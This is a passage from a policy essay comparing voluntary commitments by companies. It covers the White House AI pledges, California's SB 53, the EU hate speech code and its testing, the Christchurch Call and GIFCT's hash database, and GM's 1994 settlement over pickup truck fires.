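- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways for users to tell when a picture or recording is AI-made;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on the risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

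*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

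A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about how it does so gets the same zero as a company that leaves them unprotected, and companies can have good reasons to keep security details from potential attackers. The study therefore shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of the companies' promises two years after they were made, not that the companies broke the rest. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

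By that standard, the 2026 pledge is a step back. The 2023 companies had promised to publish reports on their models, which the researchers could score. The 2026 signatories promised more elaborate checks but did not promise to publish anything. Anyone scoring them on the auditor or the board committee would have to rely on what the companies chose to reveal.

The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they would keep them until regulations covered much the same ground. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that built on the commitments and used the Defense Production Act to legally require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments remained in place because they did not depend on it.

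### How California made safety frameworks binding

California used legislation to address the same kind of promise. From 2023 onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI and others published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At first, a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any law. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House pledge, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

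SB 53 requires a company to write, publish and comply with a framework, but it does not specify how safe the company's models must be. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

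As of 2026, a company breaches California law if its framework commits it to have outside experts test every new model for hacking ability before release and it skips the test, for example because a rival is about to launch. In 2025, skipping the test would at most have embarrassed the company. The company can still drop the test from its framework, but it has to do so publicly and explain why. Canada's deal with OpenAI includes no such protection.

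| | White House pledge | Warner's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six signatories | Developers of the most advanced models | For the main duties, developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million |
| Outside check | An auditor that the company picks | A federal board, with access 45 days before release | None required, but the company must describe any use of outside evaluators |
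| Reporting incidents | No duty | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Force | "Morally binding" | Enforceable standards | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The act has large gaps. It defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would fall well below the threshold. A $1 million fine is one two-millionth of the value of a $2 trillion company. Legislators also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits from an earlier draft. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, though Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over one of the summer's incidents cite it to argue that a company can't defend itself by saying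 its model acted on its own.

The White House pledge calls for an outside auditor, which California's SB 53 does not require, but the pledge is only a moral commitment. A signatory could make parts of it enforceable by writing its auditor and its board committee into the framework it publishes under SB 53. Failing to use the auditor would then be a violation that the attorney general could take to court. This would require no new law, and a company that refused would have to explain why it would not make these commitments legally binding.

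This route depends on SB 53 staying in force. Cruz wants any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and the Trump administration has also favoured overriding them. If Congress replaced those laws with a federal law as weak as the pledge, the companies would have fewer binding duties than they do now.

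## Social media companies' promises after terrorist attacks

On 22 March 2016, Islamic State suicide bombers killed 32 people at Brussels airport and on the city's metro. Two days later, EU justice and interior ministers said the European Commission would agree a code of conduct on online hate speech with technology companies by June. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed one on 31 May, making a promise that outsiders could measure. Six other companies signed the White House pledge on AI ten years later.

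The bombings influenced the code's deadline more than its subject. The code covers illegal hate speech, which EU law defines as public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of characteristics such as race or religion, and it is hard to see how it could have hindered the bombers. Governments already wanted something like it. The German justice ministry had a similar arrangement with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and was paying a youth protection group, jugendschutz.net, to test it that spring.

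Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, counts 12 commitments in the three-page code. The main one was to review the majority of reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content "if necessary". This was a low bar, since a company that reviewed 51 of 100 reports within a day and left every post up would have met it. But because the commitment included a number and a time limit, compliance could be measured.

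### How outside groups tested the 24-hour promise

The Commission began monitoring the companies' responses before the end of 2016, using a method close to the German one. For about six weeks, independent organisations look for posts that they believe break their country's hate speech law. They report each post as any user would, then record whether the company replies, how quickly, and whether the post is removed. If the company ignores them, they report it again through a channel that platforms reserve for trusted organisations. The Commission compiles the records and publishes each company's results. Twelve organisations took part in the first round, and 36 from 21 countries in the seventh.

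| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 58% | 61% |

The companies missed the target in the first round but have met it on average since. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credits the code with "quick progress", which is probably partly fair. Companies that had rarely answered people who reported hate speech began to do so, and Facebook went from reviewing 50% of reports within a day to reviewing 96% in 2020.

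Besides the code, the companies faced pressure from Germany. In early 2017, jugendschutz.net found that Facebook was deleting 39% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported and Twitter only 1%. In response, the German justice minister, Heiko Maas, proposed a law that threatened fines of up to €50 million if platforms did not have a system for removing plainly illegal posts within 24 hours. Parliament passed it in June 2017, and the largest jump in the table, from 51% to 81%, came in the following round. The law applied only in Germany, so it can't account for all of the improvement, but companies do not usually build a review system for one country alone.

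The later fall is harder to explain. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows Facebook down to 64% and Twitter at 54%, with only TikTok improving on the year before. Testing ended in May 2022, so Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter that October did not cause its decline. Companies may have had less to gain from a good voluntary record once a binding law was certain. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the EU had nearly agreed on it by the time of the 2022 test. The pandemic also disrupted content review, and nobody has separated the two effects. All the companies were still above 50%, so none had broken the promise, and a yearly check of only whether they had kept it would have missed the fall.

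### What the testers doubted

The organisations that ran the tests had limited trust in the results. In surveys in 2019 and 2022, Michalon asked them how accurately the official reports represented companies' everyday conduct, and the average answer was about 2.7 out of 5 both times. The Commission told companies roughly when each round would take place, and the testers believed companies could also recognise a round from the unusual pattern of reports. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the companies' European offices during the test, one tester said. A Commission official defended the advance notice as transparency and rejected the idea that it affected the results.

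The testers then ran their own rounds without telling the companies. In two rounds in 2019 and 2020, most platforms removed fewer posts within 24 hours than they had during official tests. A longer project, SafeNet, tested five large platforms continuously through 2023 and 2024. Based on 1,700 to 7,200 reports per platform, it found that most platforms fell well short of the code on average. Results also varied by country. One set of tests in 2020 found that platforms reviewed 98% of reports in Estonia and 2% in Romania, although the Estonian sample was only 48 posts.

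These figures also need some caution, because the organisations choose which posts to report and generally want stricter enforcement. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with about 15% of the reports it received, and YouTube with 3%. But comparing reports from the same kinds of organisation about the same kinds of post, with and without the company knowing it was being monitored, suggests that the official figures reflect a company's best behaviour more than its normal behaviour. Even so, good enforcement for six weeks a year is better than none.

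A more basic difficulty is that nobody outside a company can watch it review a post. Testers can see only whether it replied or removed something. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the most recent round, records no feedback from YouTube on 74% of reports and no sign of a review for 74%. These are almost certainly the same reports. YouTube may have reviewed many of them without replying, in which case the test measured whether it replied as much as how quickly it reviewed them.

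### The code under the Digital Services Act

After the weaker results of October 2021, the Commission argued for binding rules in the Digital Services Act, as Pingen noted in eucrim, a European criminal law journal. The act gave voluntary codes a formal status but did not make the 24-hour promise a legal duty. The companies spent from 2023 to 2024 rewriting their codes to qualify. No official testing took place in the meantime, so the public has no official figures for the three and a half years after May 2022, during which Twitter became X and several platforms cut their safety staff.

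On 20 January 2025, at the companies' request, the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the revised code under Article 45 of the act. The 12 signatories now include TikTok, Snapchat, LinkedIn and Twitch. They still promise to review at least half of the testers' reports within 24 hours, and they aim to review two thirds in that time.

Signing remains voluntary, but breaking the promise now has consequences for the seven signatories with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An independent auditor must check each year whether they kept to the code. The company picks and pays the auditor, as under the White House pledge, but it must publish the audit report. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it decides whether a platform has done enough to reduce the risks of its service, which is the duty at issue in its proceedings over Grok. A platform would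 not be fined just for missing the 24-hour target, but the miss would count as evidence in a case that could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The first round under the new arrangement ran from early November to mid-December 2025. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the platforms "maintained their commitment" to review most reports within a day. The Commission warned against comparing the results with earlier rounds because the method had changed substantially.

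Whether every platform kept the commitment depends on whose count is used. By INACH's count, Instagram reviewed 82% of reports within 24 hours, TikTok 77%, Facebook 72% and X 55%, but YouTube only 20%. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) gives a higher published figure for TikTok, about 90%, and states that only 241 of the 362 reports sent to TikTok were valid. Every platform tested except X said that a significant share of the reports were mistaken or open to dispute, often because the testers had used the wrong reporting channel. INACH acknowledges that the testers used three different channels, and its count omits data from two organisations for administrative reasons.

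The headline figures also leave out some of the ways companies respond to reports. X often hides a post only in the country where it was reported, and Meta often limits how many people see a post instead of deleting it. In Malta, testers reported posts in Maltese with translations attached, and the platforms removed none of them.

Despite these disputes, as of 2026 the code is the best-documented promise governments have obtained from technology companies. X's promise to Ofcom in May about how fast it reviews reports has much the same design.

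### What companies promised after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, according to Facebook, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By then, others had already copied the video. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them at upload and about 300,000 after they had been posted.

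Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. The French Embassy's *The Christchurch Call to Action* lists 17 governments, the European Commission and companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter as adopters. The United States did not join until 2021. Governments negotiated the text with the companies one by one and showed it to civil society groups once it could no longer be changed, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation*.

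The companies' commitments in the text of the Christchurch Call go much further than the hate speech code, and are much harder to measure:

- They would take "transparent, specific measures" to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, and remove it immediately and permanently.
- They would take "immediate, effective measures" to reduce the risk from livestreaming, such as picking out broadcasts for review in real time.
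- They would report regularly to the public on what they found and removed, in a measurable way and with a clear method.
- They would review how their algorithms might lead users towards such content, and make changes where this happened.
- They would coordinate across the industry, for instance by investing in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017.

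The Call does not define "immediate", which sounds stricter than "within 24 hours" but could mean a minute after upload or a minute after someone at the company notices the content. The promise of measurable reporting is the most useful of the five because it would have shown how well the companies were keeping the other four, but the companies can choose the measure themselves.

On the day of the launch, five of the companies also published their own nine-point plan, with five steps for each company to take individually and four to take jointly. This plan was also non-binding. A week later, Wright (2019) could find its full text only on a Microsoft blog.

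Facebook had made its most concrete change the evening before. Until then, it had mostly taken down offending posts and blocked users only after repeated violations. Under the new "one strike" rule, anyone who broke its most serious policies once would lose the use of Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Sharing a link to a terrorist group's statement without context would count as a violation. The rule took effect immediately, but it could stop only people Facebook had already caught, so a first-time offender could still broadcast an attack. Outsiders could read the rule but could not see how often Facebook applied it. Access Now, a digital rights group, objected to the whole approach, arguing that governments should never leave the regulation of speech to private companies because that removes due process and public accountability.

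### The rebuilt industry forum and the Buffalo attack

The companies kept their promise to invest in GIFCT. In September 2019 they announced that it would become an independent organisation, and by the Call's second anniversary it had its own staff and an executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, according to GIFCT's *Progress Continues for the Christchurch Call to Action*. Although GIFCT is a separate body, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on the board that funds it, while governments and civil society groups sit on a committee that only advises.

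GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a string of numbers that software computes from a picture or video, and nobody can reconstruct the original from it. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database. If a user uploads the same video to another member's platform, that platform's software can recognise it, and the company then decides for itself what to do, including whether to remove it.

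GIFCT's crisis protocol sets out when members should hash footage quickly. Under the version in force until 2025, the Content Incident Protocol, GIFCT's board could declare an incident when an attacker had broadcast or recorded a killing and the footage was spreading. Members then hashed the footage and its variants, and GIFCT informed the governments concerned. GIFCT first used the protocol in October 2019, when a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and streamed the attack on Twitch, a video platform owned by Amazon. About 2,200 people watched the recording there in the half hour before Twitch took it down.

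On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had written that a clip of the Christchurch video helped to radicalise him, and he livestreamed his own attack on Twitch. Twitch cut the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began, and only 22 people saw it live. GIFCT activated the protocol the same day, and its members have since added 46,280 hashes of the footage and its variants.

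The handling of the live broadcast, which Christchurch had exposed as the weakest part of the system, therefore worked far better, but the effort to contain copies did not. Somebody who had recorded the stream posted it to Streamable, a small video host, where people watched it more than three million times before the site removed it. Washington Post reporters found that a link to that copy stayed up on Facebook for more than ten hours and that users shared it 46,000 times. Facebook's hash matching could not help much, because it compares videos with other videos and this video was hosted on another site.

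The Christchurch Call of 2019 already mentioned sharing databases of "hashes and URLs" (web addresses) and asked companies to support smaller platforms. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) does not name Streamable among the members that use the hash database. It lists "URL-sharing protocols" among the topics for a group that would meet in 2026, seven years after the Call.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the platforms' role in the Buffalo shooting and concluded in October 2022 that voluntary measures were not enough. She proposed a law making it a crime for a killer to produce a video of the killing, and restrictions on livestreaming such as a delay for users whose identity the platform has not verified. In Buffalo, a delay would have been more reliable than a fast takedown, because two minutes of footage was enough for somebody to copy. It would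 also have inconvenienced many people who stream video games.

### What the Call's reviewers could not see

Nobody tested the Christchurch Call the way the anti-hate groups tested the EU code. For its first progress review, about 18 months after the launch, New Zealand and France consulted the Call's supporters about what they had done. At the second anniversary in May 2021, the leaders listed achievements including improved crisis response and the relaunch of GIFCT (New Zealand foreign ministry, *Christchurch Call Second Anniversary*). Both had happened, but these were things the companies had set up, and they don't show how much terrorist content still got through.

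New Zealand and France had also created the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of academics and civil society organisations, which began an independent evaluation in 2022. Its 20-page *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023) covers a selected sample of governments and companies and draws on questionnaires and public documents. The reviewers had no power to demand records, so they could not see what a company's filters had missed, how long a video had stayed up or how many people had watched it.

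The Internet Governance Project, an academic group in the United States, resigned from the network as the evaluation came out. It complained of "significant pushback" from senior people in governments and companies when they saw the draft assessments (Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023)). It also accused other members of withholding criticism to keep their access to officials. Its founder, Milton Mueller, later singled out India, which he said did not seem to have much official commitment to the Call (Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024)). This is one side's account, and the network did publish an evaluation, but reviewers who depend on the goodwill of the people they review have an obvious reason to soften their criticism.

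The hash database is similarly closed. When the companies announced GIFCT, EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that nobody outside knew what they were adding, how often they were wrong or how many users appealed. GIFCT has since become more open about totals, and the public can see how many hashes belong to each attack. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct items. But only GIFCT and its members can see the entries, and members have commented on just 2% of them. Of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, 76% fall under the glorification of terrorist acts. Mistakes are probably most likely in this category, since a news report can contain the same pictures as propaganda.

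The hash totals are also a poor measure of success. GIFCT lists about 90,800 hashes for Christchurch and about 120,000 for a 2022 murder in Udaipur, India, but only three for a 2023 bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, that the gunman streamed live. A low number could mean that companies contained the video quickly or that hardly anyone tried to copy it. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many copies appeared and how long each stayed up, and GIFCT publishes neither. Researchers could in principle run a test like the Commission's, but they would have to upload murder videos, which is a crime in many countries.

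By 2026 governments were less involved in the Call. In May 2024 New Zealand and France handed its coordination to the Christchurch Call Foundation, a new non-governmental body in Wellington with which Ardern remains involved. New Zealand stopped funding the work at the end of June, according to the NZ Herald. A foundation can continue the work after a government loses interest, but the coordinator is now a charity instead of a minister who could telephone Facebook.

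GIFCT has grown to 39 members. TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic joined in 2025, the same year that X, a founding member, left to concentrate on its own safety work. X could leave GIFCT without penalty, but it remains a signatory of the EU hate speech code, where leaving could count against it with the Commission.

GIFCT also rewrote its crisis protocol in September 2025, and it activated the old and new versions a total of 14 times that year. Only two of those incidents involved sharing hashes of an attacker's footage. The new version has a category for attackers who left a significant online trail without filming the attack. GIFCT spent about $216,000 in total on its incident work and the hash database in 2025, although its members pay their own moderators.

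### The laws in Australia and the European Union

Neither of the two main laws on terrorist videos took much from the Christchurch Call, because both were under way before it existed.

Australia's parliament passed its law on 4 April 2019, 20 days after the attack and nearly six weeks before the Paris meeting. The government had introduced the bill in the Senate the day before, and there was no committee inquiry. The act covers "abhorrent violent material", meaning recordings of terrorism, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape or violent kidnapping made by the perpetrator or an accomplice. A platform commits a crime if it knows of such material, or is reckless about it, and does not remove it "expeditiously". A company can be fined up to A$10.5 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is greater, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to three years.

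Passing the act so quickly made it less precise. It does not define "expeditiously", so a company can't know whether it has an hour or a day to remove a video, and lawyers and technology companies complained that the threat of prison would push companies to delete too much. The act also lets the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, notify a company that it is hosting such a video, and a court will then presume that the company was reckless unless it shows otherwise. The law does not appear to have led to any prosecution of a platform, so its effect probably comes from those notices.

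If there was any borrowing, it may have gone the other way. GIFCT's protocol also came to centre on footage that the attacker or an accomplice had produced. But both were responding to the same video, which is enough to explain the similarity.

The EU's law took much longer. In March 2018 the Commission asked platforms to voluntarily remove terrorist content within an hour of a referral from the authorities. That September, dissatisfied with progress, it proposed making the one-hour deadline compulsory. The EU's institutions were still negotiating when the Christchurch attack happened, so the companies that signed the Call in Paris knew that a European law was likely whatever they promised. The regulation passed in April 2021 and took effect on 7 June 2022, three and a half weeks after the Buffalo attack.

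Under the regulation, an authority in any member state can order a platform to remove terrorist content, and the platform must take it down or block it throughout the EU within one hour. The hour starts when the order arrives, so a video can stay up much longer if officials are slow to notice it. Platforms that repeatedly receive orders must take further measures and report on them. Companies that systematically fail to obey can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission reported in early 2024 that authorities in six countries had sent at least 349 orders by the end of 2023, and that platforms had met the deadline in all but a few cases.

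The one-hour rule thus came from an earlier voluntary request, and the Call served mainly as an argument in the negotiations. In 2020 Access Now's *Christchurch Call* page criticised the draft for relying heavily on automated filters without enough safeguards. That November the Call's advisory network urged EU governments to honour the Call's commitments, including those on human rights, in the laws they were writing. The final text does not require platforms to use automated tools. It is hard to say whether the Call influenced this, since members of the European Parliament had been pressing for the same change since before the Christchurch attack.

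Both laws also impose a duty to tell the police, which neither OpenAI's letter to Canada nor Bill C-34 contains. An Australian company commits an offence if it learns of a recording of such violence taking place in Australia and does not refer it to the federal police within a reasonable time. In the EU, a platform that learns of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the authorities. Neither duty would have covered Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages to ChatGPT in June 2025, because the Australian one concerns recordings of real violence and the European one concerns material that users share with the public.

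## General Motors' 1994 settlement over pickup truck fires

In 1994 the United States was pursuing General Motors over pickup truck fires under an existing law that let it make carmakers repair dangerous vehicles. Australia and the European Union, by contrast, had to pass new laws before they could force platforms to take down terrorist videos. The US government settled on 2 December, four days before a public hearing. GM agreed to spend a little over $51 million on road safety programmes and did not have to recall the trucks.

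### The fuel tanks and the death counts

A full-size pickup's frame has two long steel rails. From the 1973 to the 1987 model year, GM put the fuel tanks on its C/K pickups, sold as Chevrolets and GMCs, outside those rails, close to the sides of the truck. In a side crash, the other vehicle can crush the tank against the rail and force out petrol, which a spark may ignite. GM wanted the trucks to carry 40 gallons, and two 20-gallon tanks outside the frame were the easiest way to do it, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *GM Side Saddle Gas Tank Fires*. The Center is a consumer group that campaigned for a recall, so its history is partisan, but it attaches many of the documents it relies on. In one, from 1964, a Chevrolet engineer recommended putting the tank as near the centre of the truck as practical. GM moved the tanks inside the rails for 1988, after selling about nine million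 trucks with the old layout.

Federico Peña, the transportation secretary, and the Center gave very different death counts, mostly because they were counting different things.

| Whose figure | What it counts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Peña, October 1994 | People killed by fire after side crashes they could have survived | About 150, with 32 more to come |
| Peña's department, October 1994 | Extra deaths from side-crash fires in 1994, compared with Ford pickups | About 5 in the year |
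| The Center, 1995 | People killed by fire after any kind of crash | More than 600, with over 100 to come |
| The Center, through 2009 | Everyone killed in a crash that involved a fire, including those who died of the impact | More than 2,000 |

GM denied that the trucks were dangerous. Its officials said they were as safe as comparable Ford and Chrysler pickups, and that all of these were about twice as safe as the average car. Even if that was true, the tanks could still have made GM's trucks burn more often than their rivals, because fires cause only a small share of road deaths.

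The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency in Peña's department, investigated the fires separately. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994) reports that, for each truck on the road, deaths in side crashes where fire was the most harmful event were 3.4 times as common in the GM pickups as in Fords, and 6.1 times as common as in Dodges. GM blamed differences between the drivers. NHTSA replied that the rate fell sharply after GM moved the tanks in 1988. Other features of the truck changed that year too, but the drop is still good evidence against GM's explanation, since it is hard to see why the drivers would have changed at the same time.

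### The process that the deal cut short

The Center and Public Citizen, another consumer group, petitioned NHTSA for a recall in August 1992. The agency opened an investigation that December and ran crash tests. In April 1993 it asked GM to recall the trucks voluntarily, but GM refused.

On 17 October 1994 Peña announced an initial decision that the trucks had a safety defect. The next step was to be a public meeting on 6 December, where GM and anyone else could present evidence. Peña would then have made a final decision and, if GM still refused a recall, the Justice Department could have asked a court to order one. The government had gone to court over recalls only eight times since 1966 and had won seven of those cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Takes Aim at GM Pickups* (1994). It lost the other to GM, over allegedly faulty brakes.

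Peña's case had two weaknesses. The first was that NHTSA had no evidence that the trucks broke the federal fuel-system standard when they were new, though Peña argued that the law also requires vehicles to be safe in real crashes, which can be much more violent than a standard's test. The second was that his own agency had been divided. In the Los Angeles Times' *A New Model for Government-Big 3 Relations?* (1994), Charles Gauthier, who had run NHTSA's defects office, said the staff thought the risk slightly higher than in rival pickups but not "unreasonable", and recommended closing the case. The Center says the engineers on the investigation wanted a recall and more senior policy staff did not. NHTSA's October 1994 report calls the risk unreasonable, so either opinion inside the agency was split or the staff had been overruled. NHTSA's administrator took no part in the decision because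 he had done consulting work for GM.

### Six weeks of pressure

GM and its allies challenged Peña's decision in November. Bob Carr, a Michigan congressman, asked the department's inspector general to investigate it. The chief executives of GM, Ford and Chrysler wrote to President Clinton asking him to intervene, and on 17 November GM sued the department. GM had also lined up half a dozen former heads of NHTSA to testify that Peña was wrong, according to WardsAuto's *Pena Throws in Towel on GM Truck Recall*.

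GM tried to get the hearing cancelled and, when that failed, began negotiating over its format. Those talks turned into settlement talks, and the two sides reached an agreement early on 2 December. According to the Center, Justice Department lawyers did much of the bargaining. The Center also accuses one of them of a conflict of interest for having once defended Ford and for owning GM shares. More than 30 burn victims and relatives who had planned to speak at the hearing had no part in the talks. Doug Worden, burned over 55% of his body when his 1977 pickup caught fire, told reporters: "I'm not surprised GM didn't want to see my burned face" (Roanoke Times' *Victims Assail GM Settlement* (1994)).

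Peña said the decision to settle was his alone. Industry and government sources told the Los Angeles Times that the White House had almost certainly pressed him. Clinton had spent two years courting the carmakers, and his party had just done badly in the midterm elections.

### What GM agreed to pay for

GM and the government signed the final text in March 1995. GM promised nothing about the trucks themselves, whereas carmakers' later promises, such as those on automatic braking, at least applied to the vehicles they were selling. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995) sets out GM's spending under the settlement, most of it spread over five years.

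| Programme | GM's share | Did it depend on matching federal spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Public education on seat belts and drink-driving, including support for stricter state laws | $11.855 million | Yes |
| Research on vehicle fires | $10 million | No, but the two sides could agree to cancel the second half |
| Child safety seats for low-income families | $8 million | Half of it |
| Better crash-test dummies | $6.5 million | Yes |
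| Burn and trauma research | $5 million | No |
| Computer modelling of injuries | $5 million | $3 million of it |
| Research on impaired drivers | $5 million | Yes |

About $30 million of the $51 million therefore depended on the government spending similar amounts. The Center predicted in a 1995 newsletter article, which one of its lawyers later filed with NHTSA (Kido, 2000), that a cost-cutting Congress would never provide the matching money and that GM would probably spend no more than $21 million. This was too pessimistic about the settlement's terms, which required both sides to try to move any unmatched money to other safety programmes. The Center was right that GM could pay partly in staff time and facilities, but ordinary corporate overheads and spending GM had already planned did not count.

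The settlement was a contract, and either side could sue over a breach in federal court in Washington. No judge had approved it, so it was not a consent decree, and truck owners had no rights under it. GM certified its own compliance and sent NHTSA a yearly report on its spending. The department could ask for the underlying records, and all the research had to be public. These terms made verification stronger than under OpenAI's letter to Canada or the White House pledge. But the government could verify only spending, and full compliance would not have shown whether the trucks were any safer.

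In return, the department closed the investigation, agreed not to seek a recall in connection with it and withdrew the initial decision. GM dropped its lawsuit and admitted nothing. The department could open a new investigation if it received new information, but if that investigation concerned the same defect, GM would be released from its unfulfilled commitments. An official who received strong new evidence in 1996 would have had to weigh it against the child seats and research the department would lose by opening a new investigation.

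### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

Peña said that a forced recall would have taken years in court while the trucks stayed on the road (Roanoke Times, 1994), and that the programmes would begin saving lives at once. WardsAuto adds that the Justice Department had advised him he could not win. The legal risk was real because the trucks met the standard and GM could have called former agency heads to testify against him. The Center answered that Ford had recalled the Pinto and Firestone had recalled millions of tyres, even though both products met the standards of the day. But those companies gave in to pressure, so their recalls don't show what a judge would have ordered.

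Peña also claimed that the settlement would save "hundreds of lives", far more than a recall. According to the Center, which obtained the department's internal estimates under the Freedom of Information Act, the 200,000 child seats would save about three lives a year for three or four years, or roughly ten in all. The other savings depended on states passing stricter safety laws. Many states later adopted a lower drink-driving limit, but largely because Congress threatened in 2000 to withhold highway money from those that refused, so GM's advertising probably deserves little credit.

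By the government's own figures, a recall might not have saved many more lives. Peña expected 32 further deaths. If repairs had made the trucks as safe as Fords in side crashes, the 3.4-to-1 ratio suggests that about 23 of those people would have lived, assuming GM repaired every truck immediately. After several years of litigation, and with some owners ignoring the notice, as some always do, the number might have been nearer ten, about the same as for the child seats. The recall looks much better on the Center's forecast of more than 100 deaths, which covers fires after every kind of crash. Nobody settled which forecast was right, though witnesses would have argued about it at the hearing, which Peña had widened in mid-November to cover all fire crashes.

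But the government did not have to give up a recall to get child seats. The Department of Transportation could have asked Congress for the $8 million, a small sum for the department, and still pursued GM. The deal would also save different people than a recall would have. Some families got new child seats, while the owners of roughly five million pickups got neither a repair nor a warning letter. The Center called it the first defect settlement to offer owners of the affected vehicles no remedy.

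The cancelled hearing is harder to defend than the cancelled recall. Peña could have heard the evidence on 6 December and settled on the 7th, whatever his chances in court. The Center says the hearing would have covered a $23 shield that a GM vice president had sketched in 1982 as "a probable easy fix", and a 1972 test in which a fully shielded truck passed a 30-mph side crash that two standard trucks failed badly. It also says witnesses would have brought 50 new engineering documents from a former GM engineer's files. GM might have had good answers to all of this. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio held a hearing on 5 December, where victims and safety advocates testified. GM declined to attend, and the committee had no power to order a recall.

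Carr defended the deal on different grounds, arguing that ordering a recall of trucks that met every standard when GM built them would reduce "the future certainty of all regulations". Carmakers do need to know what the rules are, but a crash standard tests a few kinds of collision, and regulators often learn about other kinds only after people have died in them. That is largely why Congress gave the department a separate power over defects.

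### What happened to the money and the trucks

GM carried out at least part of the research, crashing and burning a passenger van, two kinds of car and a sport utility vehicle in its fire tests, but not a pickup with side-mounted tanks. NHTSA decided which organisations qualified for the child-seat money, and GM chose among them. The Center for Auto Safety lists an inspector general's report on the settlement in *GM Side Saddle Pickups*, but maintains that nobody ever produced documents showing that the programmes had saved hundreds of lives.

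By the Center's count, more than 350 people died in fire crashes in these trucks between the settlement and the end of 2009. That figure can't be compared with Peña's forecast of 32, because it includes frontal crashes and people killed by the impact. The trucks stayed in use for a long time. Five people died in fire crashes in them in 2009, when the newest were more than 20 years old.

Private lawsuits cost GM far more than its settlement with the government. The Center puts GM's payments to victims and their families at over $500 million, about ten times the value of that settlement. Analysts had estimated that a recall would cost $1 billion or more. A class action by truck owners in Louisiana also led to the only known attempt at a repair. Its settlement paid for research into a replacement tank, and Kennerly Digges, a former NHTSA research chief, developed one that fits inside the frame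 and survives a 50-mph side crash, but it came years too late for most of the trucks.

In the settlement's one clause on rulemaking, GM agreed to support a tougher fuel-system standard, with more realistic crash tests at around 40 mph, and to submit its research to the public record. The two sides wanted NHTSA to develop the standard "on an expedited basis". The agency issued the final rule, which applied only to new vehicles, in December 2003, almost nine years later. It raised the speed of the side-crash test from 20 mph to about 33, and that of the rear-crash test from 30 to 50. GM's old design would probably have failed the new side test, if the 1972 tests are a fair guide. NHTSA could have started without GM's promise, so it is hard to say how much the promise helped, but the deal did not stop the rule.

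## Carmakers' promises on automatic braking and on children left in hot cars

GM's 1994 settlement over pickup fires paid for research and child seats but left the trucks as they were. In March 2016, GM and 19 other carmakers promised the American government that they would fit automatic emergency braking to nearly every new car by the production year that began in September 2022, and all 20 did. This case is a good starting point for arguing that a government can do better with a deal than with a rule.

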